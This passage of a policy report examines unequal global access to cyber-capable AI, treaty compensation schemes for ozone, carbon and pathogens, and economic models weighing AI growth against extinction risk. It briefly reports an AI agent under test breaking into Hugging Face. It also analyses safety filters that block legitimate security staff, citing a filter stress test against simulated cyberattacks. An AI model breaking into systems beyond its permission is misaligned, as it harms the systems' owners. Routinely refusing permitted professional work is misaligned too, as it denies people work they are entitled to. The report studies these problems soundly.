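A country that can't rely on American companies can turn to open-weight models. Nobody can switch them off from abroad, check the user's nationality or divert security questions to a weaker system. When an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used an open model in its defence, as Kaushal notes. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) estimates from past trends that open-weight models lag the frontier by about eight months. On that trend, one as capable as Mythos Preview would appear around December 2026. The lag for a single skill may differ from the average, though, and running a large model still takes expensive chips.

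But although an open-weight release gives all defenders equal access, it gives attackers the same capability on the same day, so no defender gets a head start. In the formula above, *D* equals *A*, and any organisation that was waiting for the release is exposed for its full patching time. Attackers also face fewer obstacles than with a commercial model, because they can remove the safeguards and no company can see what they are doing or close their account.

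How much extra danger this creates depends on what attackers could already do, and Anthropic's tests after the June order suggest that this varies by task. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, found the same flaws that had alarmed the government, but Anthropic says that these didn't involve the abilities that set Mythos apart. Open models add little risk for the simpler flaws, and they let excluded defenders start work early. The eight months are valuable for the harder flaws if defenders use them.

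### Access for defenders first

Ee and Kraprayoon had proposed something close to Glasswing in a 2025 report, which called it "differential access". They aim to widen the gap between defenders and attackers as much as possible, which requires promoting access for defenders as well as denying it to attackers. They think restricted release gains time but doesn't solve the underlying problem.

They worry most about hospitals, water utilities and port authorities, which hold sensitive data or run vital systems but spend too little on security. Giving a water utility access to an AI system wouldn't help much if it has no one to check the results. They compare their plan with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines to the public. Governments would decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that fit those organisations, and send engineers to install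 them. An existing American programme is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch security flaws in hospitals.

This would narrow the gap more than adding partners would, because it shortens patching time as well as the wait for access. Funding so far is small for the task. Anthropic's August announcement included $35 million for open-source security, but as credits for its own models. Volunteers can use the credits to find flaws and draft patches, but those who are tired may mostly need paid colleagues.

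Someone must also choose which defenders get priority. Choosing those with the widest reach favours large cloud and security companies, most of them in rich countries, though their customers elsewhere also benefit. Power grids and water systems are favoured if the choice depends on how much harm an attack would do. Ee and Kraprayoon want the effort to extend to allied countries, and OpenAI has proposed including allied democracies over time. Neither proposal would do much for a poor country outside those alliances, even though an attack on its hospitals would be just as harmful.

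Chatham House suggests that middle powers negotiate with AI companies as a group. They could strengthen an existing international network on AI risks, which includes the EU, Britain, Japan and Kenya, and use it to share warnings and send response teams across borders. Together they are also large customers, which gives them some leverage over the companies. Aligning with the United States or China might bring faster access, but wouldn't guarantee it in a crisis, as ENISA found in June.

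### How often filters block legitimate users

Most people will never join a vetted programme and will use the filtered version instead. By late 2026 this was Fable 5.2, which was open to any paying customer, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The filters limit what these users can do, and a developer has reason to refuse many honest people in order to stop a few dangerous ones. Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that it had deliberately made the filters cautious and that they were triggered in less than 5% of sessions.

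That average could hide a heavy burden on a few professions. Suppose that legitimate security staff and biologists account for 2,000 of every 100,000 sessions, and that the filter interrupts 1,900 of these along with 1,000 others. It then interrupts only 2.9% of all sessions but 95% of the specialists' sessions.

Kaushal argues that India should require developers to publish how often their filters block legitimate users. The relevant measure is the false positive rate:

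$$\text{False positive rate} = \frac{\text{harmless requests blocked}}{\text{all harmless requests}}$$

He wants India's AI safety institute to treat the rate as a metric that auditors can check, and the government to buy only from developers that disclose it. He also wants some of the country's public computing power reserved for defensive security research, so that Indian defenders' work never depends on whether a foreign company's filter classifies them as attackers.

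Anthropic has already published results from a related test, in which Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten simulated cyberattack challenges. Without verification, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and with Red Team Access they blocked none, Help Net Security reports. The test shows how well the filters stop attacks at each tier, but not how often they block a hospital's security team from doing its job.

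Measuring that would be harder than Kaushal suggests, because somebody has to decide which requests are harmless, and the same question about a security flaw can come from the system's owner or from an attacker. An independent auditor could use a fixed set of requests from verified professionals and report the results by occupation and language. The auditor should also report how many dangerous requests the filter lets through, because otherwise a developer could improve its score by weakening the filter. An attacker would learn little from such broad figures, provided the test requests stayed secret.

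The proposal costs far less than building a national model and doesn't require any developer to loosen its safeguards. However, larger buyers have more leverage to make it work. India's government may be able to insist on disclosure, while a small country probably can't. The small country could still read the published figures before deciding which system its hospitals should buy.

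## Common duties and unequal means: ozone, carbon and pathogens

Restricted access widens inequality by treating users differently, but a safety measure that applies equally to everyone can widen it too. Just as a fixed compliance cost is harder for a small firm to bear, a treaty that bans a cheap chemical or puts a price on carbon can take a larger share of a poor country's income than of a rich one's. Poor countries resent this more if richer ones did most of the damage.

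A duty to report a danger can be unfair in another way, because the country that raises the alarm may pay for it while others get the protection. Let *L* be what a country loses in trade and tourism by reporting a new disease, and *b* what it gains, for instance from foreign help. Other countries have promised to pay it *T*, and *q* is the chance that they will. A government that looks only at its own balance reports the disease if

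$$b + qT > L$$

Suppose reporting costs the country $500 million and brings it $100 million, while the warning is worth $5 billion to the rest of the world. Without compensation, the country loses $400 million by reporting. A guaranteed payment slightly above $400 million would make reporting worthwhile, but if the government sees only a one-in-five chance of being paid, the promised sum has to exceed $2 billion. This calculation exaggerates the temptation to stay silent, because governments also report out of a sense of duty or because their scientists would publish anyway, but a promise that nobody can enforce is still worth much less than its face value.

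### Late deadlines and the ozone fund

In the mid-1980s rich countries used most of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were thinning the ozone layer, which filters out radiation that causes skin cancer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits CFCs and related substances. China and India used little at the time but expected to build refrigerators for hundreds of millions of homes, and both stayed out at first. If they had never joined, their growing use of CFCs could have cancelled out much of the other countries' cuts.

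The treaty gave developing countries extra time from the start. A developing country qualified if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person each year, according to Green Cooling Initiative's *Ozone Protection Fund* (2024). Developed countries had stopped using virtually all CFCs by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010, according to a press release on CSRwire. By then the substitutes were proven and cheaper. The final limit was the same for all countries, so the extra time didn't become a permanent exemption.

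China and India wanted money as well as extra time. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the "agreed incremental costs" of complying. These are the costs of making a product with the substitute minus the costs of making it the old way. If converting a refrigerator factory costs $2 million, the new coolant adds $300,000 and better machines save $200,000, the incremental cost is $2.1 million. The fund doesn't pay for extra capacity, or for the share of a factory that a company from a rich country owns. In the first section's test, the payment brings *C* close to zero, so the poorer country gets the protection almost free.

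NDC Partnership explains that donor countries refill the fund every three years and pay according to the UN scale of assessments, which depends mainly on national income. This means they don't have to negotiate each country's share from scratch. The 2003–05 round came to $573 million, of which $474 million was new money and the rest was unspent contributions, interest and other income.

Donors share control of the spending with developing countries. The executive committee has seven members from each group, according to IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023). If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group. The seven donors would therefore need the votes of four developing-country members, even though three would be enough for two-thirds. In practice the committee decides by consensus, but each side knows that it can't outvote the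 other.

Article 5 of the treaty also recognises that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on the financial help and technology they receive. A developing country that has done what it can but hasn't received enough help may notify the treaty's secretariat. Nobody may then start non-compliance proceedings against it until the parties have considered the case.

By 2025 donors had pledged $5.14 billion, the committee had approved $4.49 billion and $3.90 billion had been paid out, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. Developing countries had phased out 510,094 tonnes of production and consumption, weighted by the damage each substance does to ozone, or about one kilogram for every $7.65 paid out. CFCs are gone from these countries' legal markets, and the countries are ahead of schedule in phasing out the less damaging substances that replaced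 CFCs, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025).

Many of these chemicals also warm the climate, and the fund claims to have avoided greenhouse gas emissions at 7 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide. This figure counts the whole reduction as the fund's work, though some factories would presumably have switched anyway as CFCs disappeared from world markets. But even if the fund caused only a tenth of the reduction, the cost would be 70 cents a tonne, which is still very cheap.

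Most of the money for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals went to countries that used a lot of them. The smallest users received about $350 million and the others $3.7 billion. The funding formula compensates countries for the cost of conversion and isn't designed to reduce poverty, so a country with little to convert, such as one with no refrigerator factory, qualified for little money.

Payment didn't guarantee compliance either. In 2018, atmospheric measurements revealed new emissions of CFC-11, which researchers traced largely to eastern China, where production should have ended years earlier. The emissions fell again after the Chinese government cracked down. The Environmental Investigation Agency now complains that the fund spends too little. The committee approved $138 million for projects in 2025, according to the Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025), although the parties had agreed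 on a budget of $965 million for 2024–26.

### Why the ozone bargain was cheap

Ozone depletion was unusually easy to solve. A couple of dozen companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont alone made about a quarter. Governments could therefore cut supply by regulating a few factories. DuPont and its competitors could also develop and sell substitutes, so a ban threatened their old product but created a market for a new one.

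Rich countries also had strong reasons to act in their own interest. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty's benefits to the United States, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, would be more than 100 times the cost, and more than 60 times even if no other country joined. Paying developing countries to take part protected that gain, and the $3.9 billion spent so far averages only about $110 million a year for all donors combined.

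Besides offering money, the treaty put pressure on countries to join. Its members may not trade in the controlled substances with non-members, so a poor country that imported its CFCs could hardly stay out. Without the fund, this rule would have forced poor countries to pay for a problem they had barely caused.

Carbon dioxide is much harder to control, because it comes from power stations, cars, steelworks and farms in every country. Cheap substitutes for coal and oil have appeared only recently, and some industries still lack them. Paying every developing country's incremental costs would take far more than $110 million a year. The ozone fund is therefore a good model for compensating poor countries, but it doesn't show that rich countries would pay when the cost is large.

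### Kyoto's exemption and its carbon credits

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required 37 industrialised countries and the European Community to cut their emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels, on average, in 2008–12. Developing countries had no binding limits. This followed the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country should help protect the climate, but those that have polluted more and can afford more should do more.

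Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the Kyoto Protocol set no date by which developing countries would take on the same duties. A few months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any agreement that bound the United States without binding developing countries in the same period. The United States never ratified the treaty. China, which had no limit, became the largest emitter around 2006. The exemption spared poor countries the cost of meeting limits, but it also helped keep the two largest emitters outside those limits. Poor countries bear much of the damage from a hotter climate.

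Under the Kyoto Protocol, developing countries could get money through the Clean Development Mechanism. A company that cut emissions in a developing country, for example by building a wind farm, could earn credits and sell them to buyers in rich countries, who counted them towards their own targets. Roughly half of the registered projects were in China and a fifth in India, while all of Africa had less than 3%. Countries with few factories and power stations had few emissions to cut. Each project also had to pay outside auditors, and because part of that cost was fixed, it was a heavier burden for small projects.

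The mechanism paid the market price, even when cutting emissions cost far less. Some factories earned credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making a refrigerant. The legal scholar Michael Wara estimated in 2007 that these credits would bring in about €4.7 billion, while destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. A fund that paid only the incremental costs could have achieved the same reduction for about a fiftieth of the price, leaving money for poorer countries. After 2012, European demand largely disappeared and the price of credits fell below €1 a tonne, and countries that had counted on this income had no claim to further payments.

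### The EU's carbon border charge

In January 2026 the European Union began applying a carbon charge to imports of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. European producers in these industries must already hold permits for their emissions. Without a charge at the border, they could lose business to foreign competitors who pay nothing for carbon, and production could move abroad with no benefit to the climate.

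Vicente Hurtado Roa, an EU official, told African parliamentarians in 2025 that the EU's carbon border charge would help ensure fairness. Many objected, and Esther Passaris of Kenya warned of "economic colonialism", according to African Business' *Africa braces for impact of EU carbon border tax* (2025). One side was comparing firms and the other was comparing countries. Charging a Kenyan and a German steelmaker the same price for the same emissions is fair to both firms. But Africa has contributed little to global emissions, so MacLeod (2023), in *Is the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism fair on Africa*, asks how the charge fits with countries' differentiated responsibilities.

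The charge is phased in gradually. European producers still get some free permits, up to a benchmark based on efficient plants, and importers get a matching deduction. Both shrink by 2.5% in 2026 and disappear by 2034. Suppose the benchmark for steel is 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne and carbon costs €87. In 2026, the charge on a tonne of steel is about €3 if the mill emits 1.5 tonnes, but about €90 if it emits 2.5 tonnes, because the deduction covers only emissions up to the benchmark. By 2034 the two charges would be about €131 and €218. The charge is therefore low in the early years only for relatively clean producers, and many African exporters have higher emissions.

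African Business suggests that Mozambique could gain because its electricity comes mostly from hydropower. But for aluminium, the rules so far count only emissions from production itself, not those from power stations, so clean electricity doesn't yet lower the charge. Exporters that can't document their emissions face default values, which may be higher than their actual emissions.

The most widely quoted loss estimate comes from the African Climate Foundation and LSE's *Implications for African Countries of a Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2023), which uses two economic models and a carbon price of €87 a tonne. In one model, Africa's GDP falls by 0.91%, or $25 billion at 2021 levels, while in the other no African country loses more than 0.18%. Devex's *Will Europe's landmark climate scheme make Africa poorer* led with the $25 billion figure, but the study describes the impact as moderate.

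The models differ less on who would be hurt. Africa would lose a larger share of its GDP than any other region, because it sells so much to the EU and several of its exports are more carbon-intensive than competitors' goods. The EU buys 26% of Africa's fertiliser exports and 16% of its iron and steel exports. Aluminium exports to the EU could fall by up to 13.9%, though some of the metal would go to China and India instead. The least developed African countries would each lose at most 0.17% of GDP, but 11 of them would lose between 1.5% and 8.4% if the EU extended the charge to all imports.

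These are forecasts, and actual losses will take years to measure. Importers will buy the first certificates in February 2027, for goods imported in 2026.

The EU considered exempting the least developed countries from the charge and decided against it. In 2022 the European Parliament asked for these countries to receive aid worth at least as much as the charge would raise. In 2023 the EU told a UN trade meeting only that support "could include technical and financial assistance". By then it had assigned the revenue to a fund for clean technology within Europe, so African exporters would help pay for their competitors' new equipment.

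An African government that introduces its own carbon tax can keep revenue that would otherwise go to Europe, because the EU deducts from its charge any carbon price a producer has already paid at home. Tim Dobermann of the International Growth Centre, a research organisation, calls this incentive "quite beautiful" in African Business. Exporters still pay, however, and the government needs officials who can measure emissions. South Africa was the only African country with a carbon tax when the EU charge began.

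### Indonesia's virus samples

Poor countries have more leverage in negotiations over pathogens, because vaccine makers need samples of a new virus and can't always get them elsewhere. For decades, countries had sent influenza samples to WHO-coordinated laboratories, which passed them to vaccine makers free of charge. In late 2006, Indonesia stopped sending its samples of H5N1, a bird flu that had hit the country hard.

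Fidler (2008) writes in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* that Indonesia acted after an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. WHO acknowledged that patent applicants had claimed modified versions of shared viruses without the consent of the countries that supplied them. Indonesia objected that developing countries gave the samples away and then couldn't afford the products made from them. In March 2007 the United States and Japan offered six countries, including Indonesia, $18 million for vaccine production and a stockpile, but this didn't end the dispute.

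Indonesia based its legal case on the Convention on Biological Diversity, which recognises countries' sovereign rights over their biological resources. Fidler thinks this is a poor fit, because the convention rewards countries for protecting valuable plants and animals, while H5N1 had spread to Indonesia from elsewhere and everyone wanted to eradicate it. The United States argued that new international health rules obliged countries to share samples without preconditions. But those rules mention only "public health information", which may not include virus samples.

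Withholding the samples was dangerous because it made H5N1 harder to track and could have delayed a vaccine for Indonesians too. Unlike letting a treaty lapse, it was reversible, so Indonesia could end the danger as soon as it got a satisfactory offer. Indonesia resumed some sharing in September 2007, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, though the underlying dispute continued.

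Four more years of negotiation produced the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011. *Attitudes towards transfers of human tissue samples across borders* describes how rich countries had resisted writing specific benefits into the contracts for virus samples. They largely gave way. A company that receives samples from WHO's network must now sign a binding contract with WHO. A vaccine maker chooses at least two commitments from a list, such as donating 10% of its vaccine production during a pandemic or reserving 10% at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also pay yearly contributions that together equal half its running costs. WHO spends most of this money on preparing poorer countries.

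These contracts now cover roughly a tenth of future pandemic flu vaccine production. Peter Horby, an infectious disease researcher, argued in *One world, one health* that Indonesia's refusal had done some good by forcing people to think about fair sharing. No flu pandemic has yet tested whether companies will deliver the vaccines or whether governments will allow exports.

The framework's limited scope also matters more every year. It covers only influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, and its definition of the materials that trigger a contract leaves out genetic sequences, according to *Navigating the policy landscape*. A company that can make a vaccine from a sequence alone may never need a sample or have to sign a contract. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* reports doubts that WHO has as much bargaining power as the negotiators expected.

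### Omicron and the wait for vaccines

On 24 November 2021 South African officials told WHO about a new variant of the Covid-19 virus, soon named Omicron. Within days, Britain, the EU and the United States had closed their borders to most travellers from South Africa and several of its neighbours. The restrictions came at the start of the region's summer tourist season. The scientist Tulio de Oliveira also warned that his colleagues could run out of the laboratory chemicals they needed for their research if flights stopped.

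The travel bans probably protected other countries very little. Dutch authorities soon found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa had raised the alarm. South Africa's warning was more useful, because it gave other governments time to speed up booster vaccinations. Britain lifted its ban in mid-December and the United States at the end of the month. International health rules oblige countries to justify such restrictions but provide no compensation for the countries they harm, which may discourage the next government that finds a dangerous variant from reporting it.

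Africa was also far behind in getting vaccines. When South Africa reported Omicron, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with about 6% in low-income countries, according to Our World in Data. By 2024 the share in low-income countries was still only about a third. Sometimes the obstacle was low demand rather than supply. South Africa had recently asked manufacturers to delay deliveries because too few people were coming forward, though months of waiting may have contributed to the low turnout.

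Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines would have averted 45% more deaths in low-income countries if every country had vaccinated 20% of its people by the end of 2021. That target was set by COVAX, an international programme to buy and distribute vaccines. COVAX planned to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach one billion until January 2022. It was still raising money while rich countries were signing contracts for the earliest doses, and in the spring of 2021 India stopped exports from COVAX's main supplier to deal with an outbreak at home.

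COVAX eventually delivered two billion doses to 146 countries and saved an estimated 2.7 million lives in the poorer ones, according to CEPI (2025), a vaccine-funding coalition that helped run the programme. If the estimate is roughly right, COVAX did a great deal of good, but it couldn't get poor countries a fair place in the queue for vaccines.

### The Pandemic Agreement's missing annex

In May 2025 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which is supposed to prevent a repeat. Article 12, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2025), sets up a system that links the sharing of pathogens to the sharing of vaccines, tests and treatments. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its production of these products as it made them. It would donate at least 10% of its production and make the rest of the 20% available at affordable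 prices. Binding contracts would secure these commitments, and WHO would distribute the products according to health risk and need.

The fixed share was one of developing countries' main demands, according to *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025). It would still leave a large gap, because low-income and lower-middle-income countries have nearly half of the world's people and WHO would get at most 20% of the world's vaccines. If participating companies made only half of those vaccines, WHO would receive 10%. Other duties in the agreement are much softer. For example, rich countries only have to "consider" setting aside some of their own purchases. Article 12's list of benefits also leaves out compensation for lost trade or tourism, so it wouldn't have covered South Africa's losses from the travel bans.

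None of this is in force. The negotiators left the working details to an annex, and countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until they adopt that annex. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. Negotiators missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex, and Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) reports that they asked for up to another year.

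The main dispute is about what a company must promise before it can use a pathogen's data. African countries want regional centres to keep control of the data and want manufacturers to sign contracts with WHO before they get access. The EU prefers several routes to access, including open databases (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). More than 80 developing countries submitted draft contracts in December 2025. Rich countries have also argued for anonymous access to genetic sequences, according to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Anonymous access would make it impossible to know which companies to ask for vaccines.

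Americo Zampetti, the EU's chief negotiator, calls the developing countries' approach "transactional" and says the annex is holding the whole agreement hostage. Sharing data openly saves time. Chinese scientists published the sequence of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna had designed its vaccine two days later. A long contract dispute at that point could have led to many deaths. But companies could sign a standard contract years in advance, as they do for influenza, and then get the data immediately. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reports that Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, said there was nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side had committed to.

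Negotiators in the September round reached no consensus even on which pathogens the annex should cover. But Ramakrishnan (2026) describes some convergence in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, a report for an advocacy group that supports the developing countries' position. The ninth round ended on 13 November 2026 without an annex. The new target is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Negotiators plan three more sessions between January and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026).

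### What makes compensation enforceable

| Measure | What poorer countries get | Who pays | What they can do if it doesn't arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Agreed incremental costs and later deadlines | Rich countries, by the UN scale | Notify the secretariat, which suspends non-compliance proceedings |
| Clean Development Mechanism | Income from selling credits | Buyers of credits | Nothing |
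| EU carbon border charge | A deduction for carbon taxes paid at home | The exporter or its customers | Nothing, since aid is at the EU's discretion |
| Influenza framework | Vaccines, medicines and help with preparation | Companies | WHO can enforce its contracts |
| Pandemic Agreement | A target of 20% of production | Participating companies | Nothing until the annex is in force |

A formula matters because it tells each donor what it owes. In 2009 rich countries promised developing countries $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, without agreeing on each donor's share or on what would count. According to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, donors reached the total in 2022, two years late. Every donor could blame the others for the shortfall. The ozone fund's contributors can't do this as easily, because anyone can compare a country's payment with its assigned share.

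Advance payment is most valuable when everyone will want the same thing at once. COVAX had to compete for vaccines during the emergency, when an extra dose for Malawi meant a later dose for someone in London. The influenza contracts divide the supply before anyone knows who will need it most. The yearly contributions also pay for laboratories and training that remain useful even if a company later breaks its contract.

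Equal voting prevents donors to the ozone fund from redirecting their contributions without the consent of most of the developing countries on the committee, though it doesn't raise any money. European institutions, by contrast, could decide on their own to spend the border charge's revenue in Europe.

Rich countries accepted these terms mainly because they needed something in return. China and India could have undone the ozone treaty, and Indonesia had viruses that vaccine makers wanted. Small countries had little leverage, but they benefited because the rules covered a whole class of countries. Under the 0.3-kilogram test, Malawi had the same claim as India to have its incremental costs paid.

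A country loses this kind of leverage once it shares its data. South African scientists published Omicron's sequence almost immediately, which helped everyone but left their government with nothing to withhold when other countries imposed travel bans. A country that reports dangers promptly therefore needs a binding promise of compensation before they appear.

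## Slowing a technology for safety and who pays for the delay

If advanced AI would have raised the income of a farmer in Malawi or cured her illness sooner, a slowdown harms her even though it imposes no formal duty on her. A lawyer in Boston with a good income and good doctors loses less by waiting. The two may therefore want AI to advance at different speeds even if they agree about how dangerous it is.

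### The value of life at different incomes

Economists estimate how much people value safety from their choices about small risks, such as how much extra pay they want for a dangerous job. For a 40-year-old American, a typical estimate is about $10 million per life saved. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, spreads this sum over 40 remaining years, which makes a year of life worth about $250,000. Average American consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. Jones calls this ratio *v*:

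$$v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}$$

Here *u(c)* is the well-being, or utility, a person gets from a year with consumption *c*, and *u′(c)* is the utility of one more dollar. In standard models *v* rises with income, because a richer person gains less from an extra dollar and has more to enjoy in an extra year. *v* describes how much risk a person would accept to become richer, so a low *v* doesn't mean that a poor person's life matters less.

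Jones's simplest case uses logarithmic utility, in which doubling someone's income adds the same amount to their well-being however rich they are. If *c* is measured as a multiple of average American consumption, *v* is then 6 + ln *c*. For someone who consumes a tenth as much as the average American, *v* is about 3.7.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by a fraction *g* for each year it runs, but has a yearly chance *δ* of killing everyone. People choose *T*, the number of years to run it. The chance of surviving that long is *e*^(−*δT*), and survivors have a utility of *v* + *gT*, where *v* is its starting value. People therefore maximise

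$$e^{-\delta T}(v + gT)$$

One more year adds *g* to the survivors' utility, but it also puts a fraction *δ* of everything they have at risk, which costs *δ*(*v* + *gT*). They should stop when the two are equal, which gives

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta} - \frac{v}{g}$$

Jones sets growth at 10% a year and the risk of extinction at 1% a year, a risk figure he describes as "completely made up". With *v* = 6, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, over which consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about one in three.

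He notes that people with low consumption would be more willing to gamble. In the formula, lowering consumption to a tenth of the American average raises *T* to 63 years and the accepted risk to about 47%. The poorer person would accept more risk because they start further from the standard of living at which either person would stop.

These enormous risks depend on logarithmic utility, which has no upper limit. Jones also tries *u* = 7 − 1/*c*, in which extra money loses its value much faster and utility never exceeds 7, however wealthy someone is. The ratio *v* is then 7*c* − 1, and people stop running the AI when it reaches *g*/*δ*, which is 10. The average American runs the AI for only 4.5 years, while someone with half the consumption runs it for 11.5 years.

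| Utility | Consumption (US average = 1) | *v* at the start | Years of use at 1% yearly risk | Total risk | Years of use at 2% yearly risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1 | 6 | 40 | 33% | 0 | 0% |
| Logarithmic | 0.1 | 3.7 | 63 | 47% | 13 | 23% |
| Steeper | 1 | 6 | 4.5 | 4% | 0 | 0% |
| Steeper | 0.5 | 2.5 | 11.5 | 11% | 5.4 | 10% |

A steeper utility function makes everyone far more cautious, but the average American and the poorer person still disagree. They disagree most at a yearly risk of 2%, where the poorer person would switch the AI on and the average American never would.

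The steeper formula can't describe the poorest people. It gives life a negative value below a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, which implies that death is preferable to living on so little. Billions of people live on less than that and plainly don't prefer death.

*T* measures how long people use a dangerous AI, but the same reasoning can show roughly when waiting for a safer one is worthwhile. If AI would add 10% a year to incomes, a one-year delay leaves every later year's income about 10% lower. The delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least *g*/*v*, which is 1.7 percentage points for the average American and 2.7 for someone with a tenth of the consumption. Both figures are probably too high, because life becomes more valuable as incomes grow, but the poorer person still needs a larger reduction in risk to justify each year of delay.

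### Who gets the growth and who bears the risk

All this assumes that the poor share fully in the growth, which Korinek (2024) gives a reason to doubt in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*. Wages rose with output after the Industrial Revolution because labour was scarce. If machines can do any job a person can, labour will no longer be scarce, and the gains from growth may go mainly to people who own machines.

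Suppose the person with a tenth of average American consumption gets growth of 5% a year instead of 10%. With logarithmic utility and a 1% risk, *T* falls from 63 years to 26, well below the average American's 40. If they get less than 3.7% growth, they wouldn't run the AI at all. So the poor are the more impatient group only if they can expect a decent share of the gains.

They might also get more than an equal share. At a summit in India in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said that AI could bring growth of 10% a year in developed countries and wondered whether India might reach 20 or 25% (Outlook Business, *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India*, 2026). At 20%, the poorer person would run the AI for 82 years. The answer for the same person therefore ranges from 0 to 82 years, depending on the growth rate, which is unknown.

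The risk may be unequal too, since a cyberattack or an engineered pandemic would probably hit poor countries harder. If the poorer person faced a yearly risk of 2% while the average American faced 1%, the poorer person would want to stop after 13 years, long before the American would.

Future generations make no difference in Jones's simple model, because their number cancels out when each future person would gain from the growth and lose from extinction. They do matter in his second model, in which people take a single risk of extinction when they launch the AI. With the steeper utility, people should accept a risk of at most 4.9% for growth of 10% a year, and at most 7.1% even if the AI made everyone infinitely rich at once. The 7.1% limit falls toward zero as people give more weight to the distant future. A poor parent who cares about distant descendants might therefore want more caution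 than the simple model implies.

People can accept a higher risk of extinction from AI if it also improves medicine. If AI halved the yearly death rate, the acceptable risk for 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to 29%. Jones explains that a longer life and a risk of extinction are "in the same units", whereas extra money soon loses its value. Future people would live longer too, so giving them more weight can also raise the acceptable risk. In one of Jones's cases, it exceeds 90%.

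Jones leaves out safety research, although he notes that waiting may be best while it can still reduce the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's paper and adds the option to pause. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

### Delay for the old, the ill and the poor

If AI could cure most diseases, a delay would mean deaths it could have prevented, as well as lost income. This is central to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case against long delays. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching AI that is far more capable than people to operating on a patient who may die in surgery but will die without it.

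His simplest calculation gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If it succeeded, medicine could keep their yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately, rather than never, raises life expectancy if

$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any risk below about 97%. But few people would stake their lives on such odds, and Bostrom's later versions allow for this by giving extra years less weight when a life is already long.

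They also let safety improve over time. If the initial risk is low, the best choice is usually to launch at once. If the risk is higher, it is usually best to wait, but typically for less than ten years. If the risk is extremely high and hardly falls, it is best never to launch. Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress does too because a short wait is enough. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study. In many of his cases, the best plan is therefore to build the system quickly and then delay wide use for some months or a few years.

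The best launch date for a person also depends on how long they have left to live. Suppose a launch today would have an 80% chance of success, and two years of safety work would raise this to 85%. Someone with an average of 40 years left has a 95% chance of surviving the wait, so waiting raises their chance of living to see a successful launch from 80% to 81%. Someone with an average of 10 years left has only an 82% chance of surviving the wait, so waiting lowers their chance of seeing a successful launch to 70%.

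Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and, in the case of the old and ill, less time to wait. People in poor countries are younger on average, which is a reason to wait, but he finds that this doesn't fully make up for their shorter lives. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore favour an earlier date than counting everyone equally. The view that a person who has reached about 70 has already had a full life would instead favour the young and a later launch, but Bostrom rejects it.

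The argument about poverty depends on who would get the new medicine, and the history of unequal access to Covid-19 vaccines and morphine is not encouraging. If rejuvenation treatments reached poor countries ten years after the launch, only about 37% of people there with an average of ten years left would live to receive them. The rest would have faced the risk of an early launch for very little benefit.

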